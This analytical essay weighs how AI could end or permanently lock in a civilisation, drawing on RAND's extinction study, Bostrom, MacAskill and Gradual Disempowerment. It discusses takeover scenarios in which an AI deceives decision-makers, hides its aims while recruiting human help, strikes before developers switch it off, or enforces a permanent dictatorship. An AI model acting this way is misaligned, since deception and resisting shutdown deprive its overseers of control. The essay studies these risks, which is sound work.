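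*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) makes a more general argument, based on evolution, that general intelligence may undermine any species that has it. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and studies of mass extinctions do not list intelligence among the traits that helped animals to survive. Humans took some 290,000 years to develop farming and only 10,000 more to develop nuclear weapons. Klotz argues that this is not a coincidence, because the ability to understand and manipulate the world is also the ability to disturb it in ways that nobody can fully predict. Klotz thinks an AI system with general intelligence would have the same defect, even if its goals were exactly those its makers intended.

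If Klotz is right, a civilisation could keep perfect control of its AI and still die out, and a machine successor would face the same danger. But the evidence is thin. Klotz compares horseshoe crabs, a whole lineage of species, with humans, a single species. Primates as a group are far older than humans, and only one primate species has had nuclear weapons. As he concedes, past extinctions don't show how a species able to deflect an asteroid would have fared. He also grants that humanity's 300,000 years are too short a trial, and that people can pass on knowledge of how to manage risks. He replies that intelligence seems to create dangers faster than it learns to deal with them. But humans are the only known case, and so far they have created the means of their extinction without using them.

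The same shortage of cases affects every claim about civilisations in general. We know of only one technological civilisation, our own, and it has so far neither lost nor kept control of superintelligence. We therefore cannot survey civilisations, but we can take each cause of failure separately and ask what it depends on.

Wherever matter and energy are limited, having more of them helps an AI system achieve most aims, whoever built it and whatever it is made of. This part of the argument would probably hold on any planet.

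Whether an AI learns its goals depends on how it is built. Humans turned to machines that learn because nobody managed to write down everything an intelligent system needs to know, and other species might run into the same obstacle. But some might copy their own brains into machines, or breed living minds for intelligence over thousands of years. The copies would start with their makers' motives, good or bad, and the breeders would have a long time to notice problems. Each route could still go wrong in its own way, which is a reason to be wary of assuming that every civilisation would face humanity's difficulties.

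How much a civilisation's members compete depends on its politics, and perhaps on its biology. Evolution works through competition, which might make intelligent species quarrelsome, but it has also produced ant colonies, whose members cooperate closely. A species with a single government, or with no strong sense of separate interests, would have no rivals to race against and could test a new AI system for a century, but it might also have nobody to point out flaws in the test.

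A civilisation's ability to oversee AI depends on its speed relative to the AI's. Electronic circuits switch much faster than nerve cells fire, and aliens with biological brains would presumably face a similar gap. But their technology might have advanced at a different pace from ours. If a species had taken ten thousand years to get from steam engines to computers, its institutions would have had far longer to adapt than ours have.

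A civilisation must avoid building AI it cannot control for as long as it lasts. If the chance of failure were 1 per cent in every century, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent, over ten thousand years, and close to 100 per cent over a hundred thousand. Any sufficiently long-lived civilisation would therefore almost certainly fail if the risk stayed constant, but not if the risk fell fast enough. If it started at 1 per cent and halved every century, the total would stay below 2 per cent for ever. Whether the risk falls in this way depends on whether a civilisation can learn to control AI, and perhaps on whether well-behaved AI can help to contain AI that behaves badly. Nobody knows whether it will fall this way for our own civilisation, let alone for others.

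Spreading to other planets might reduce the risk, as Garrett hopes, but distance does little to stop software. A ship takes months to reach Mars, while a radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes. A colony that accepts programs from the home planet could therefore receive a dangerous system long before any warning about how it behaves. The colony could refuse all such messages, but it would lose most of what it could learn from the home planet. Even that would not stop a system able to build spacecraft, and Garrett describes a post-biological civilisation as "especially well-adapted to space exploration". Living on several planets offers real protection against a war or plague that stays on one of them, but much less against an AI system that survives its makers and can reach the other planets.

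## How could AI end a whole civilisation, its machines included?

Technological civilisation would end for good only if no human or machine could keep industry and science going or restart them. Human extinction would not be enough to cause this unless the AI also failed or had never become able to carry on alone. Nor would extinction be necessary, because some people could survive without their descendants ever rebuilding industry.

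It is hard to construct a scenario in which AI kills everyone and the machines also fail. An AI able to track down the last survivors in the mountains could probably also keep a power station running. If the AI still relied on human engineers, it would stop working soon after society collapsed, probably before everyone was dead. Either machines that might continue or people who might rebuild would be left, so anyone who predicts total loss has to explain why both would fail.

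### The chain of failures

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) break the path to an AI catastrophe into steps: a hazard appears, its effects spread, people fail to stop it, a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows, and the survivors fail to recover. For example, if an AI system attacked an electricity network, the blackout would cut off phones and computers, so repair crews could not coordinate and the blackout would last longer. Water and food supplies would fail. Switching off the AI might no longer help, because a single action can start a series of failures that continues without it.

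Each step needs its own evidence. A study showing that failures spread through power networks does not show whether humanity could recover from them. Sienicki and Sienicki put no numbers on any step. They also assume that human extinction would destroy humanity's future prospects, and they accept that anyone who counts successors would have to change that assumption. For a whole civilisation to end, there must be an extra step in which the machines stop as well.

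Let C be a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, M the event that the machines stop for good, and N the event that nobody ever rebuilds. Then

P(C and M and N) = P(C) × P(M given C) × P(N given C and M).

The following numbers are invented and show only how the sum works.

| Step | Chance, if the steps before it have happened |
|---|---|
| An AI system starts something dangerous | 50% |
| The effects spread widely | 40% |
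| People fail to stop them | 50% |
| A catastrophe on the scale of civilisation follows | 50% |

Multiplying these gives a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. Suppose that in half of these catastrophes the AI still depends on people. The machines are then certain to stop, but the survivors have a 90 per cent chance of rebuilding, so the chance of total loss is 10 per cent. In the other half, the AI can look after itself. People then have only a 20 per cent chance of ever rebuilding, but the machines have only a 10 per cent chance of ever stopping, so the chance of total loss is 10 per cent of 80 per cent, or 8 per cent. The average is 9 per cent, and 9 per cent of 5 per cent gives a 0.45 per cent chance of total loss overall, or about 1 in 220.

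Multiplying averages would give a much higher answer. Across all the catastrophes, the machines stop in 55 per cent and nobody rebuilds in 45 per cent, which would give about 25 per cent instead of 9. This calculation wrongly treats the two events as unrelated. An AI's ability to manage without people makes it less likely that the machines stop and more likely that nobody rebuilds. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against the same mistake when they refuse to multiply the chances of outcomes that share causes. They also keep a separate term for endings without a catastrophe, which would cover a world in which people gradually handed everything to machines and died out peacefully, and the machines later stopped.

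### How hard it would be to kill everyone

RAND, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They tried to refute it by working out how an AI might use nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change to kill everyone. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try.

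The team thinks some people would survive even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads. The fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland.

Pathogens worried the team more. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave over 800,000 alive, but a combination of engineered pathogens might come close to killing everyone it reached. The AI would then have to find the communities that had isolated themselves. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report, in which the team could neither call this a likely extinction risk nor rule it out.

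Ordinary global warming would leave some habitable places, perhaps near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the weight of plastic made in a year, could make all of Earth uninhabitable for humans. According to The Sociable, the report calls this a true extinction threat but finds it unclear how AI would help bring it about.

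Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction: that objective, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating without people. None of the scenarios could happen by accident.

The last requirement, that the AI can survive without people, makes total loss less likely. An AI that could keep running indefinitely without people would be a machine successor, so an AI that killed everyone would usually leave a civilisation behind. There are two exceptions. An AI might be able to run for a few years on stored fuel and spare parts, long enough to hunt for survivors, but be unable to make new chips. Or its weapon might keep working after the AI had stopped, as the greenhouse gases would. The Sociable's list of an AI's minimum requirements for the gas scenario does not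 include survival without people.

*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, Existential Risk Observatory's reply to the study, argues mainly that an AI that had already taken control could do as it liked for billions of years, for example by ordering one part of the population to kill another. RAND's scenarios instead involve a secret attack on a working society. The objection is a good one if humans could never regain control. But it makes human extinction more plausible and total loss less so, because an AI with that much time could build its own industry before it got rid of anyone.

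The academic literature is similarly cautious about extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species*, a review published by Cambridge University Press in 2025, lists three ways AI could lead to a global catastrophe. AI could make war more destructive or more likely to escalate, it could speed up dangerous science faster than people learn to govern it, or people could lose control of a system with superhuman planning ability. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks the last of these has the most direct link to extinction, but calls extinction "a very high bar" even for several disasters at once. The review also cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to human extinction or something equally bad. Those answers concern what happens to people, not whether machines would continue afterwards.

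### What machines need from people

AI systems exist only because a very large industry makes and maintains the equipment they run on. According to the RAND report, quoted in The Sociable, the infrastructure that AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down" if a pandemic killed enough people.

Electricity would probably fail first. Gas and coal plants need a constant supply of fuel, nuclear reactors need new fuel every year or two, and a data centre's emergency generators usually have enough diesel for a few days. Solar panels and dams would last longer, but storms bring down power lines, and a factory needs months to build a replacement for a burnt-out transformer. Cooling systems would also clog and pumps would wear out.

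Chips fail more slowly, but they are much harder to replace. If 5 per cent of a data centre's processors failed each year and nobody could make more, half would be left after about 13 years and 1 per cent after about 90. Making new ones requires extremely pure silicon, special gases and printing machines. The machines used for the most advanced chips are so complicated that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, supplies them. ASML buys lenses, lasers and thousands of other parts from firms in many countries. Much of what the engineers at these companies know is practical skill that nobody has written down.

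A self-sustaining machine industry would have to do all of this. One that made 99 per cent of its own components would still stop when its stock of the rest ran out. A capable AI could simplify the problem by using older, less efficient chips that are easier to produce, or by storing decades' worth of the parts that are hardest to make. It would also need something to do the physical work. RAND warns in a separate paper on robotics that hostile AI may need only a software update to gain a physical form through millions of robots, though it adds that existing good practice could reduce the danger. The robots' motors and batteries would also wear out and need replacing.

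Until machines can do without people, almost any disaster that ended industrial society would also end AI. For now, this dependence makes total loss possible in a fairly simple way, and it gives an AI that plans ahead a strong reason to keep people alive.

### War accelerated by AI

AI could make an uncontrolled global war more likely by shortening the time people have to think. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke call such a war one of the oldest pictures of total disaster in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*. Suppose two nuclear powers use AI to read radar signals and recommend a response. One system mistakes a test launch for an attack, the other detects the preparations to retaliate, and each government has a few minutes to decide. The resulting war destroys cities, power stations and data centres. Smoke blocks the sunlight, and harvests fail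 for years. The remaining machines stop for lack of power and repairs, and the survivors never rebuild.

The RAND team examined three ways in which AI might start a nuclear war. A government might deliberately give AI a role in launch decisions. An AI might deceive decision-makers with propaganda that made a strike seem necessary or with false technical data. Or it might break into nuclear control systems at a future time when safeguards were weak. None of these requires superintelligence, and a false alarm could start a war without any bad intentions.

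Such a war could be worse than anything in history, but it's hard to see why it would end civilisation permanently. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports one estimate that more than five billion people could die after a war between Russia and the United States, mostly from famine, and another study that predicts less smoke and milder effects. If the worse estimate is right, about three billion people would survive, roughly the world's population in 1960, when people were already building computers and launching satellites. The survivors would face ruins and hunger, but they would be rebuilding technology that had already been invented.

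War is more likely to end civilisation in combination with another disaster. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that a world recovering from nuclear war would be less able to deal with a new threat. According to RAND, a pathogen would not need to kill quite so many people if nuclear weapons then struck the survivors' settlements. But each added disaster would also have to happen, and someone would have to cause most of them deliberately.

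### Machines that destroy their makers too early

An AI system might be able to destroy industrial society before it could replace it. For example, it could design a pathogen and get a laboratory to make it. If most of the population died, the power would fail and the AI would stop running within weeks or years, leaving a scattered human population and no working machines.

An AI could quite plausibly become able to design a deadly disease before it could do without people. Designing a disease takes mainly knowledge, and the AI could hire or deceive people to do the laboratory work. It would need robots, mines and chip factories on a large scale to replace people, and these take time to build however clever their designer is. Nobody knows how long the interval between the two would last.

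The motive is less plausible. Most goals give an AI reason to stay in operation, an idea Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. A system clever enough to end society should notice that doing so would destroy its own power supply, so it would do better to wait. But it might act anyway if it thought its developers were about to switch it off or a rival AI was about to overtake it. A less capable system might pursue its goal without understanding the consequences. And an AI that obeyed a human user would need no motive of its own. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that carried out nerve gas attacks in the 1990s, wanted to kill everyone except a few thousand of its own members, and tried to turn anthrax into a weapon. A similar group with an obedient AI might not care whether the AI survived.

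As with war, the survivors would probably prevent total loss, because the AI could not pursue them once it had stopped. The main exception would be a weapon that spread by itself. In 2024, leading biologists called for a halt to work on "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in all known life. They fear that such bacteria could get past the immune systems of people, animals and plants. If they are right, the bacteria could keep spreading long after the last computer had failed, and might destroy survivors' food as well as infect them. Nobody has made mirror bacteria, and their effects in the wild are very uncertain. Even so, this is probably the simplest way for AI to cause total loss, because the AI would not have to keep running until everyone was dead.

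### War between AI systems

Machines that could do without people might still destroy one another. After humans had died out or lost all influence, several AI systems, each with its own factories and weapons, might compete for land, energy and metals. If they fought a war that none of them could win quickly, it might destroy so much of their industry that none could ever repair what was left.

Rival AI systems would have good reasons to avoid war. Suppose two systems are fighting over industry worth 100, war would destroy 40 of it, and each has an even chance of winning what is left. Each can expect 30 from fighting, so any division that gives each more than 30 is better for both. They gain more from a deal when war would be more destructive. They might still fight if both were overconfident. If each thought it had a 90 per cent chance of winning, each would expect 54, and no division of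 100 could satisfy them both. They might also fight if neither could trust the other to keep a bargain, or if one put its rival's destruction above everything else.

Bostrom doubts that war between great powers would last for ever, since a treaty or a conquest would probably end it. A conquest would leave a winner, so civilisation would not end. Industry that can reproduce itself is also very hard to eliminate. A single surviving factory that doubled its capacity every year would have about a million times its original capacity after 20 years. If an attack had an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 1,000 sites, the chance of destroying them all would be 0.99^1000, or about 0.004 per cent.

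That calculation assumes that each site's survival is independent of the others. But if all the sites ran the same software, one hidden flaw might let an attacker disable every copy at once. Total loss through war between AI systems would therefore be most likely early on, when the machines had few factories, or among systems similar enough to share a weakness.

### A machine successor that later stops

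A machine civilisation might also end without an enemy. It could finish what it was trying to do, break down, or run out of resources.

Suppose an AI's only goal is to prove a list of ten thousand theorems. It takes over the world's computers, lets people die out because they are using electricity, and builds an industry to supply more power. When it has proved the last theorem, it has no further use for the industry and stops maintaining it. This scenario is coherent but unlikely, because the goal has to be strictly finite. A goal such as making money or keeping a machine in good condition has no last step. Even the theorem-prover might keep checking its proofs for ever, since it could never be completely certain that they contained no mistakes. There would also have to be no other AIs, or only ones with equally finite goals, because an AI with an open-ended goal could take over the abandoned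 factories.

Internal failure seems more likely, since machines that copy themselves also copy their faults. If every control system came from the same original, an error that had done no harm for a thousand years might disable all of them in the same week. A society of machines might also be very good at maintaining its equipment but bad at dealing with anything new, such as a change in climate or a shortage of some metal, and its makers would no longer be there to help. A superintelligence would know about these dangers, though, and could keep several different designs, test its copies against one another and store spare factories in remote places. So breakdown is a bigger threat to machines that are just capable enough to live without people than to machines far cleverer than their makers.

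A machine civilisation on one planet need not run out of resources for a very long time, because it could recycle most materials and the Sun will shine for billions of years. Bostrom describes a danger on a larger scale, in which self-replicating machines race to settle space and waste resources to get ahead of their competitors. That could greatly shorten a civilisation's life, though it might already have spread across many stars by then. He also points out that it may be best to save energy until the universe is older and colder, when some computing will need less of it. A machine civilisation that seems from afar to have stopped might therefore only be waiting.

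### Would survivors rebuild?

Anyone who predicts a permanent collapse must explain, as Bostrom demands, why people would not rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a long delay is not enough, since even a thousand years without civilisation would show only that recovery was slow. ÓhÉigeartaigh names Maher and Baum, MacAskill, and Belfield among those who have studied what might lead to recovery or extinction after a collapse. The most obvious obstacles to rebuilding are a small population, lost knowledge and a lack of fuel.

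Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. They could not revive industry straight away, because too few of them could be spared from growing food, but their numbers could grow. If 800,000 people survived and the population grew by 1 per cent a year, it would reach 800 million after about 700 years, which is roughly the world's population when the Industrial Revolution began. At 0.04 per cent a year, close to the average from the start of farming to the first factories, it would take about 17,000 years.

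Another catastrophe might kill the survivors in the meantime, and the RAND report stresses that a small population would be much more vulnerable to one. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is below 1 in 870,000. At that rate, the risk over 17,000 years would be at most about 2 per cent. The danger would be greater for a few thousand people in one valley, or for survivors on a planet damaged by war or extreme heating.

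Knowledge would be easier to keep than skill. Paper books can last for centuries in a dry place, and millions of copies exist worldwide. Most digital records would be lost within decades as disks failed. Survivors would know that electricity, vaccines and engines were possible, which their ancestors had to discover, and they could take old machines apart to learn how they worked. Some language models are small enough to run on a laptop, so survivors with a solar panel might use one to answer questions about medicine and farming until the laptop broke. But making steel takes skills that are hard to learn from reading, and a society that spent several generations focused on finding food might stop teaching its children to read.

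Fuel is a more serious problem. People have already mined much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach, and a new industrial revolution might have to begin without it. Some coal remains near the surface. Charcoal can smelt iron, as it did for thousands of years, and water can drive machinery, as it did in the first cotton mills. The ruins would contain enormous quantities of refined steel, copper and aluminium, so survivors would need much less energy to obtain metal than their ancestors did. But nobody has industrialised without cheap fossil fuel, so nobody can be sure it is possible. A shortage would probably slow recovery rather than prevent it.

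History is only a rough guide to whether survivors would rebuild. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that epidemics killed 90 per cent of the indigenous population of the Americas after Europeans arrived. Many peoples survived, but conquest prevented them from rebuilding their own states, so their history does not show what they would have done if left alone. A surviving AI might similarly stop people from rebuilding, but its machines would still be running, so civilisation would be permanently restricted rather than ended.

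AI could also cause repeated collapses, in which survivors rebuild, become able to make powerful AI again, and lose control of it again. This fits Bostrom's description of recurrent collapse unusually well, since the same technology would cause each collapse. But, as Bostrom points out, the chance of staying in such a cycle falls with each repetition. If each cycle had a 90 per cent chance of leading to another, the chance of getting through 20 of them would be only 12 per cent. Eventually people would either solve the problem or fail to recover.

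### Could another intelligent species evolve?

If nobody survived, Earth might still produce another technological civilisation. Bostrom estimates that the planet will remain habitable for about a billion years. He thinks it far from certain that a new intelligent species would evolve in that time, and less likely if the catastrophe also killed the great apes and our other close relatives.

The answer depends on how often evolution produces such a species. Suppose that it happens at random, on average once in every T years. The chance that it does not happen in a billion years is then

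e^(−1,000,000,000 / T).

If T is 100 million years, the chance of failure is less than 0.01 per cent. If T is a billion years, it is 37 per cent, and if T is 10 billion, it is 90 per cent. We have very little evidence about which value is closest to the truth. Animals have lived on Earth for more than 500 million years and have built one technological civilisation. Dinosaurs lived for over 160 million of those years and left no sign of machines. A T of 100 million years therefore looks optimistic, but a single success is compatible with a very wide range of values, especially since we could only have found ourselves on a planet where a success had occurred.

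Whether another technological civilisation would evolve on Earth also depends on the kind of catastrophe. A disease that infected only humans would leave chimpanzees, monkeys and all other species alive, so evolution would not have to start from the beginning. Gases that made the whole planet too hot for people would probably kill most other large animals, and mirror bacteria might damage plants and animals everywhere. An AI disaster would have to do harm on that scale to make it likely that no such civilisation ever evolved again.

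## How could AI limit a civilisation permanently without ending it?

A civilisation may keep its power stations, laboratories and schools and still lose most of its potential. One way this could happen is through lock-in, where nobody can change how things are. The French monarchy and the Soviet Union both fell, though they had looked permanent to many people who lived under them. The argument for taking lock-in seriously is that AI could remove the things that bring such regimes down.

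The strict definition leaves out a society whose immortal rulers could change its laws but never want to, even though their subjects would be as stuck as if change were impossible. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill therefore prefers a looser definition from *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost any intellectual work that people can.) Under this definition, a feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and far fewer possibilities remain likely afterwards. For example, suppose ten ideologies each have a 10 per cent chance of governing the distant future, and after a war two of them have a 49 per cent chance each. Much has become locked in, although nobody knows which of the two will win.

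MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves wildly and then settles in one slot. He is answering people who think history will always be in flux because it always has been.

### How AI could remove the causes of political change

Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of values perfectly, and to build institutions that competently pursue them for at least millions of years and plausibly trillions. MacAskill gives the example of a single power that dominates the world and wants to make a constitution permanent. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It then puts the AGI in charge of the police and the army, or builds police and military robots that obey the constitution, and stores copies of the AGI in many places.

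A regime could store a mind that understood the intentions behind its rules, which would remove reinterpretation as a cause of change. Written constitutions keep their words, but later judges read them differently, and nobody can ask the authors what they meant. The regime could also reload the original mind from time to time to check whether the working versions, which learn and change, still had the same goals.

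Ordinary decay would not be much of an obstacle, because computers can compare several copies of a file and restore any part that differs from the majority. Suppose the AGI takes up ten trillion bits, each stored copy of a bit has a one in a million chance of flipping in a year, and the regime keeps nine copies and repairs them annually. A bit is lost only if at least five of its nine copies flip in the same year. The chance of that is about

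126 × (10^−6)^5 ≈ 1.3 × 10^−28,

where 126 is the number of ways to choose five copies out of nine. Across ten trillion bits and a trillion years, the chance of even one lasting error is about 0.1 per cent. But the calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, so it does not cover a bad repair program that damages all nine together.

Rulers have also depended on people who could refuse to obey. In Romania in December 1989, the army changed sides and Nicolae Ceaușescu's government fell within days. Robots with approved software would not change sides out of sympathy with a crowd, and a government that needed more of them could copy the software and build more bodies. It would no longer need many people willing to enforce its rule.

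A dictator's death often brings change too. Stalin died in 1953, and three years later his successor Nikita Khrushchev denounced him. MacAskill imagines that Stalin could have copied his mind into a computer, or trained an AGI to imitate him closely, and then filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. No one would have had to succeed him, so there would have been no succession crisis. Even if a regime's rulers did die, they could design the next generation. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and a dictator would not have to spy on subjects who sincerely approved of him. People who learned to edit their own minds might also make themselves unable to doubt a religion or a party.

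Foreign armies ended Nazi rule in Germany, but a world government would have no foreign enemies. Lock-in doesn't strictly need a world government, though. If weapons technology made defence much easier than attack, several powers could each keep their own order indefinitely, or bind themselves to a treaty that their AI systems enforced. New inventions and natural disasters have upset other regimes. MacAskill thinks both would matter less as a civilisation approached technological maturity, because it would have little left to discover and would be much better at predicting floods and epidemics.

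A regime would not need all of this at the start. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders who can hold power for 10 years use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. The regime's chance of lasting depends on how quickly its risk of failure falls. If each stage had a 10 per cent chance of failure, it would have about a 6 per cent chance of surviving the 27 stages needed to pass a billion years. If the chance of failure began at 10 per cent and halved at every stage, it would have about an 81 per cent chance of lasting for ever.

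### A permanent dictatorship

There is plenty of evidence that people in power would want to make their beliefs permanent, and they have often tried. Between 1209 and 1229 Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. MacAskill cites this and several twentieth-century purges as examples. He also expects rapid AI progress to turn a small lead into a decisive one, so one country or alliance might soon become far stronger than all the others. A ruler who could live indefinitely would have a selfish reason to keep power as well as an ideological one.

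A dictator's ability to lock in his rule with AGI is much less certain. If he wants an AGI to enforce his constitution, he has to give it exactly that goal, and nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. If training gave the AGI a slightly different goal, he would have given control of his army to a system that might keep itself in power instead, which could still result in lock-in, but not the kind he planned. A careful dictator might foresee this and keep human officers, who could refuse his orders.

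A permanent dictatorship would not necessarily stop technological progress. A dictator might support research to get better weapons or a longer life, and his civilisation might reach technological maturity under laws that nobody could ever improve. Another dictator might ban research because any discovery could help a rebel. Bostrom suggests that constant surveillance, together with drugs or other chemical control of the brain, could make such a regime impossible to overthrow.

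### A gradual loss of human influence

People might also lose control of their civilisation without a coup, a dictator or a hostile machine. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well mainly because they need people to work in them. Voting and consumer choice help, but this dependence matters at least as much, and it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. They fear that AI will end the dependence by being cheaper and better than human workers.

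The economic step begins with competition between firms. A firm that uses AI for work and decisions will tend to beat one that pays people to do or supervise the same things. In the United States, workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and household spending accounts for around 70 per cent of the economy. As more firms switch to AI, wages become a smaller share of income, and the economy responds less to what households want. Students also have less reason to spend years learning a skill that a machine may soon have, which makes it easier to replace more workers.

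A hypothetical country shows how people could become richer and weaker at once. At first it produces 100 units a year, 60 as wages and 40 as profits and rents. The government taxes all of this income at 30 per cent, so workers supply 18 of its 30 units of revenue. After AI has taken over most work, the country produces 400 units, but only 20 are wages. Revenue has risen to 120 units, of which workers supply 6. The government gives households 80 units. Together with their after-tax wages, this gives them 94 units, up from 42, and most of them are very happy with the change.

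Their position is much less secure, however. Two-thirds of the government's budget now goes to people who supply 5 per cent of its revenue. If they went on strike, little would stop, and if they refused to join the army, robots could replace them. Meanwhile, AI companies want land and energy for data centres and can pay more for them than households can. If the prices of food, housing and power rose fivefold, households could buy less than half as much of them as at the start, even though the economy was four times the size. Kulveit and colleagues call this absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable but their share of economic power shrinks.

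The cultural step concerns what people believe and who persuades them. In the past, an idea that badly harmed the people who held it tended to die out with them. If AI systems can create, spread and store an idea, it can survive even when it harms its human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give a harmless early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, manipulative personality called Sydney. News stories and posts about it entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour even in another company's model. In the invented country, households might get their news, advice and much of their companionship from AI systems, and would find it harder to notice a common interest or act on it.

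As people lose bargaining power, they also lose political influence. Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes, run offices and fight wars, and Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly's argument that this need helped to make states more responsive. It gave even autocrats a reason to educate their people, which Kulveit and colleagues connect with the later move to democracy in South Korea and Taiwan. If the invented government halved its payments to households, it would free a third of its budget and lose almost no production. Voters could still remove it if elections remained fair. But AI companies would have the money to influence politicians and public opinion, and each success would bring them more money.

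The weakest step in this argument is from economic usefulness to political power. Retired people do little paid work, yet in many democracies governments are afraid to cut their pensions. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, although oil made its government much less dependent on ordinary taxpayers. Saudi Arabia, also rich in oil, has never elected a national parliament. These cases suggest that good institutions can survive citizens' loss of economic bargaining power if they are strong beforehand. The parallels are loose, though, because pensioners have working children and even oil states need human police.

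People might also use AI to defend themselves. If everyone had an assistant that served their interests, it could warn them that their influence was shrinking and help them organise. Kulveit and colleagues argue that making individual systems obedient is not enough, because a firm or government that held back for the public good would lose ground to others that did not. Such competition could make this difficult, but voters have dealt with similar problems before, for example by banning child labour so that no factory could gain from using it.

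*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and a similar scenario, points out that both assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. But mass unemployment might cause riots, bank failures or a ban on new data centres long before households lost the power to object. A slow change gives people more warning than a sudden takeover, as long as it hurts them early enough. In the invented country the harm comes too late, because people's incomes more than double first.

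If all three steps happened, people would lose control of the civilisation, but AI systems might still run experiments, argue about policy and change its course. The civilisation as a whole would be stuck only if neither humans nor machines could redirect it.

### Competition that nobody can stop

In a 2004 essay, *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom described how that might happen. He imagines a world of minds that run as software and can copy themselves. Those that earn more can afford more copies, so the most productive kind of mind gradually comes to make up the population. If friendship, music and play take time and earn nothing, minds that care about them become rarer. Minds might also replace parts of themselves with specialised programs that work better, until nobody was left who experienced anything.

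The difference in efficiency need not be large. Suppose 99 per cent of a population enjoys music and grows by 4 per cent a year, while the other 1 per cent only works and grows by 5 per cent. The workers would make up half the population after about 480 years and 99 per cent after about 960. This could happen without anyone attacking the music lovers or even disliking them. A group that noticed the trend and spent resources trying to reverse it would grow even more slowly.

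In this example, however, the music lovers survive as a small share of a much larger population, and there may be far more of them than at the start. They die out only if resources run short and they cannot keep what they own. Strong property rights or weapons that favour defence would protect them. MacAskill thinks a star system might be so easy to defend that its first owners could hold it indefinitely, in which case a society of musicians could keep its star however productive its neighbours became.

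Patience would also help minds keep their values under competition. A mind that loved music could work as hard as its rivals for a million years and play music afterwards. This would fail if the competition never ended, or if some of the mind's copies stopped caring about music and grew faster than the rest.

In the 2004 essay, Bostrom proposes a "singleton" as the remedy, meaning a single top-level authority that could restrain competition everywhere. It might be a democratic world government, but it would need enough power to stop any group from growing too quickly. In the wrong hands, the same power would support a permanent dictatorship, so a civilisation might escape one kind of lock-in by accepting another. A treaty that limited only the most destructive kinds of competition would be less dangerous but easier to break.

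### How permanent would it be?

Holden Karnofsky has argued that this century could shape the next several billion years. In *Weak point in most important century*, he treats lock-in as one of the less secure parts of that argument. He still thinks a society could stay the same for billions of years if enough of it were digital, because anyone who wanted stability could use stored copies to undo any change. Finnveden and colleagues make the more limited claim that institutions could become so stable that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action could interrupt them.

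To have an even chance of lasting a billion years, an order would need a yearly chance of being overturned below about 1 in 1.4 billion. There is no historical precedent for such stability, since no institution has existed for more than a few thousand years. That does not prove it is impossible, because no past regime had digital copies of its founders.

Error correction deals well with random copying mistakes but less well with drift in goals. An AGI that never learned anything new would enforce its constitution faithfully but would not know how to apply it to things its authors had never imagined. An AGI that kept learning might come to understand words such as "person" or "harm" differently. Reloading the original AGI would reveal some changes, but the original might be unable to follow the reasoning of a much more capable descendant. The regime could limit how capable its enforcers became,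 but it would then be easier to outwit.

Rivalry would be a particular problem for a government of copied dictators. Stalin trusted almost nobody, so copies of him would have reason to distrust one another, and each might want to be the one who ruled. Copies that shared an impersonal goal, such as enforcing a particular constitution, would have less to fight about, but they could still disagree about facts and strategy, especially if they governed planets so far apart that exchanging messages took years.

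New discoveries threaten any regime that has not yet reached technological maturity. A regime that allows research has to survive every invention on the way there, including better AI. Forbidding research avoids most of these shocks, but somebody could always discover something in secret. The danger may be greatest for a regime that stops at roughly today's level of technology, because a single clever rebel could be a serious threat to it.

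Contact with another civilisation could also end lock-in, because even a world government cannot rule out rivals beyond Earth. MacAskill thinks there is roughly an even chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe if no civilisation from Earth did. A regime that stayed on one planet to keep its people under control might therefore one day face aliens who had expanded. Settling other planets would give the regime more resources to deal with them, but its distant colonies might rebel.

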